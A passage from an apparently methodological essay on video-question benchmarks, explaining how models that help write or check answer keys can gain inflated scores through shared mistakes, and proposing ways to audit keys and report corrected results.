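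| Claude Fable 5.1, with video tools | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, with video tools | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% |
| Human volunteers | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with video tools | 54.7% |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | 19.0% |

A model that checks answer keys can raise its own score in two ways. It may approve a wrong key because it misreads the video the same way the key's writer did, which raises its *m*. It may also reject a correct key because it misreads the video, which removes a question it would have failed and raises its *a*. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the sound candidates, and it approves the keys for 98% of those and 70% of the other sound candidates. This filtering alone raises its accuracy to nearly 68% on the sound items that remain, even though all their keys are correct. Another model that starts at 60% but whose errors are unrelated to the checker's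 would still score 60%.

The published results show that this advantage has limits. With fixed frames, Claude Opus 5 chose an answer other than the key on 43% of the items, or about 363 questions whose keys it had approved. The selection evidently didn't leave only questions that are easy for Claude. The mismatches also make Claude's approval weak evidence that those keys are correct.

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude is fairly safe, since any advantage from the checking went to Claude. For the same reason, Claude's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is less safe. The models with tools also may not all have answered the same questions. Song and colleagues report that tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by 19.8 points on matched items, but the difference in the table is only 13.8 points.

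Someone should also check the questions on which models agree on an answer other than the key. Any two of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with tools gave the same answer about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose the key on only 70.6% of items, so it and GPT-6 Astra can't have agreed on the key for more than 70.6%. If they answered the same questions, they must have agreed on some other answer at least 9% of the time, or on about 75 of the 840 items. Some of these will be shared mistakes and others wrong keys. The failure screen makes wrong keys more likely here than in an ordinary benchmark.

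### Checking keys when models outscore people

GPT-6 Astra scored 24 points higher than the volunteers. The volunteers' score is probably imprecise, because their results in the four groups of questions (56%, 68%, 56% and 40%) would fit a sample of only 25 questions per group. With 100 questions in total, the margin of error would be about ten points, but GPT-6 Astra is still clearly ahead.

This weakens the usual way of finding wrong keys, in which a person answers the questions and the benchmark's builder checks any answer that differs from the key. Suppose 10% of the 840 keys are wrong and everyone, human or model, picks those wrong keys 10% of the time. By the formula, the volunteers, who score 55%, answer 60% of the questions with correct keys correctly, and GPT-6 Astra, which scores 79.3%, answers 87% of them correctly. The key is then wrong in 20% of the cases where a volunteer disagrees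 with it and 43% of the cases where GPT-6 Astra does. The model's disagreements are therefore a better guide to which keys to check, though the model would still be wrong in more than half of them.

People who score low on a test may still be able to settle a dispute over one of its answers, because describing what happens in a five-second clip is much easier than finding that clip in an hour of video. A builder can ask one model for the timestamps that best support the key and another for those that best support the rival answer. A reviewer then watches both clips, and the footage around them, without knowing which answer is the key. For the coffee-cup question, the reviewer would watch the wearer carry the cup to the desk, then check that nobody moved it before the question time.

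This works well for disputes about where something is or what happened first. To settle a count, the reviewer needs a timestamp for every instance that either model claims, and must still watch the rest of the relevant footage for any that both missed. EC-Bench's volunteers counted far better than any model, so models do not outperform people on every kind of video question. If a question requires expert knowledge, such as whether a surgeon's grip is correct, the reviewer must be an expert too.

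When two careful reviewers have seen all the evidence and still disagree about an item's answer, the builder should leave the item out of the main score, because a mismatch with its key is not reliable evidence that a model is wrong.

### Reporting scores when some keys are wrong

The simplest precaution is to leave every model that helped build a benchmark off its leaderboard. Wang and colleagues did this for *VIRA-Bench*: the 11 models tested include none of the four GPT, GLM and Claude models that helped to build it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it tends to exclude the models that readers most want to see tested, because builders usually want the strongest models to write and check their questions. The *VIRA-Bench* leaderboard has no GPT or Claude models.

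Exclusion also does not correct the wrong keys. In the worked example, removing the synthesizer's relative prevents the false comparison, but the remaining model still scores 64.5% instead of the 67% it would get with correct keys. An exclusion list may also miss models that share the synthesizer's mistakes, such as its later versions or other companies' models trained on its output. A reasonable compromise is to publish the construction models' scores in a separate table, outside the ranking.

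Mixing generators reduces the advantage without excluding anyone. Suppose seven models each write a seventh of the questions, 10% of each model's keys are wrong, and each model repeats 60% of its own mistakes and 15% of the others'. A generator's average *m* is then 21%, and its advantage over an equally good outsider falls from 4.5 points to 0.6. If the seven models share many of their mistakes, the outsider's disadvantage will be larger. The builder should also record which model wrote each question and publish every model's score on each generator's questions. This takes almost no extra work and lets readers look for self-bias themselves.

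A second score that leaves out the disputed items shows how far a ranking depends on them. The builder should define a disputed item before looking at the leaderboard, for example as any item on which three named models all reject the key. Otherwise, it is too easy to choose a definition that favours one model. The second score will usually be higher for every model, because the rule also removes some of the hardest questions with correct keys, so it should appear beside the full score rather than replace it.

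If 20 of 1,000 items are still unresolved after review, settling them can't change any model's score by more than two percentage points. It can change the gap between two models by up to four, because correcting a key can make one model's answer wrong and the other's right. A lead of less than four points is uncertain unless the two models' answers to those 20 items limit the possible change to less than the lead.

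A random audit also allows a direct correction. Suppose people carefully check 500 items and find 50 wrong keys. That gives an *e* of 10%, and each model's answers to those 50 items give its *m*. Rearranging the formula gives

*a* = (measured accuracy − *em*) / (1 − *e*)

For the two models in the example, this gives (69 − 6)/0.9 and (64.5 − 1.5)/0.9, both 70%. With 50 wrong keys, the estimates of *e* and *m* add about two points of uncertainty to each result. The results are therefore too imprecise to rank models with similar scores, but they do show that the original gap was doubtful.

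Builders should publish corrected answer keys as numbered versions, keep the old keys available, and give a reason for each change. They should also publish every model's answer to every item, so that anyone can rescore a model against the new keys in seconds, even after the company has retired it. Each published score needs the version number of the key used, since a two-point rise may come from a better model or from 20 repaired keys.
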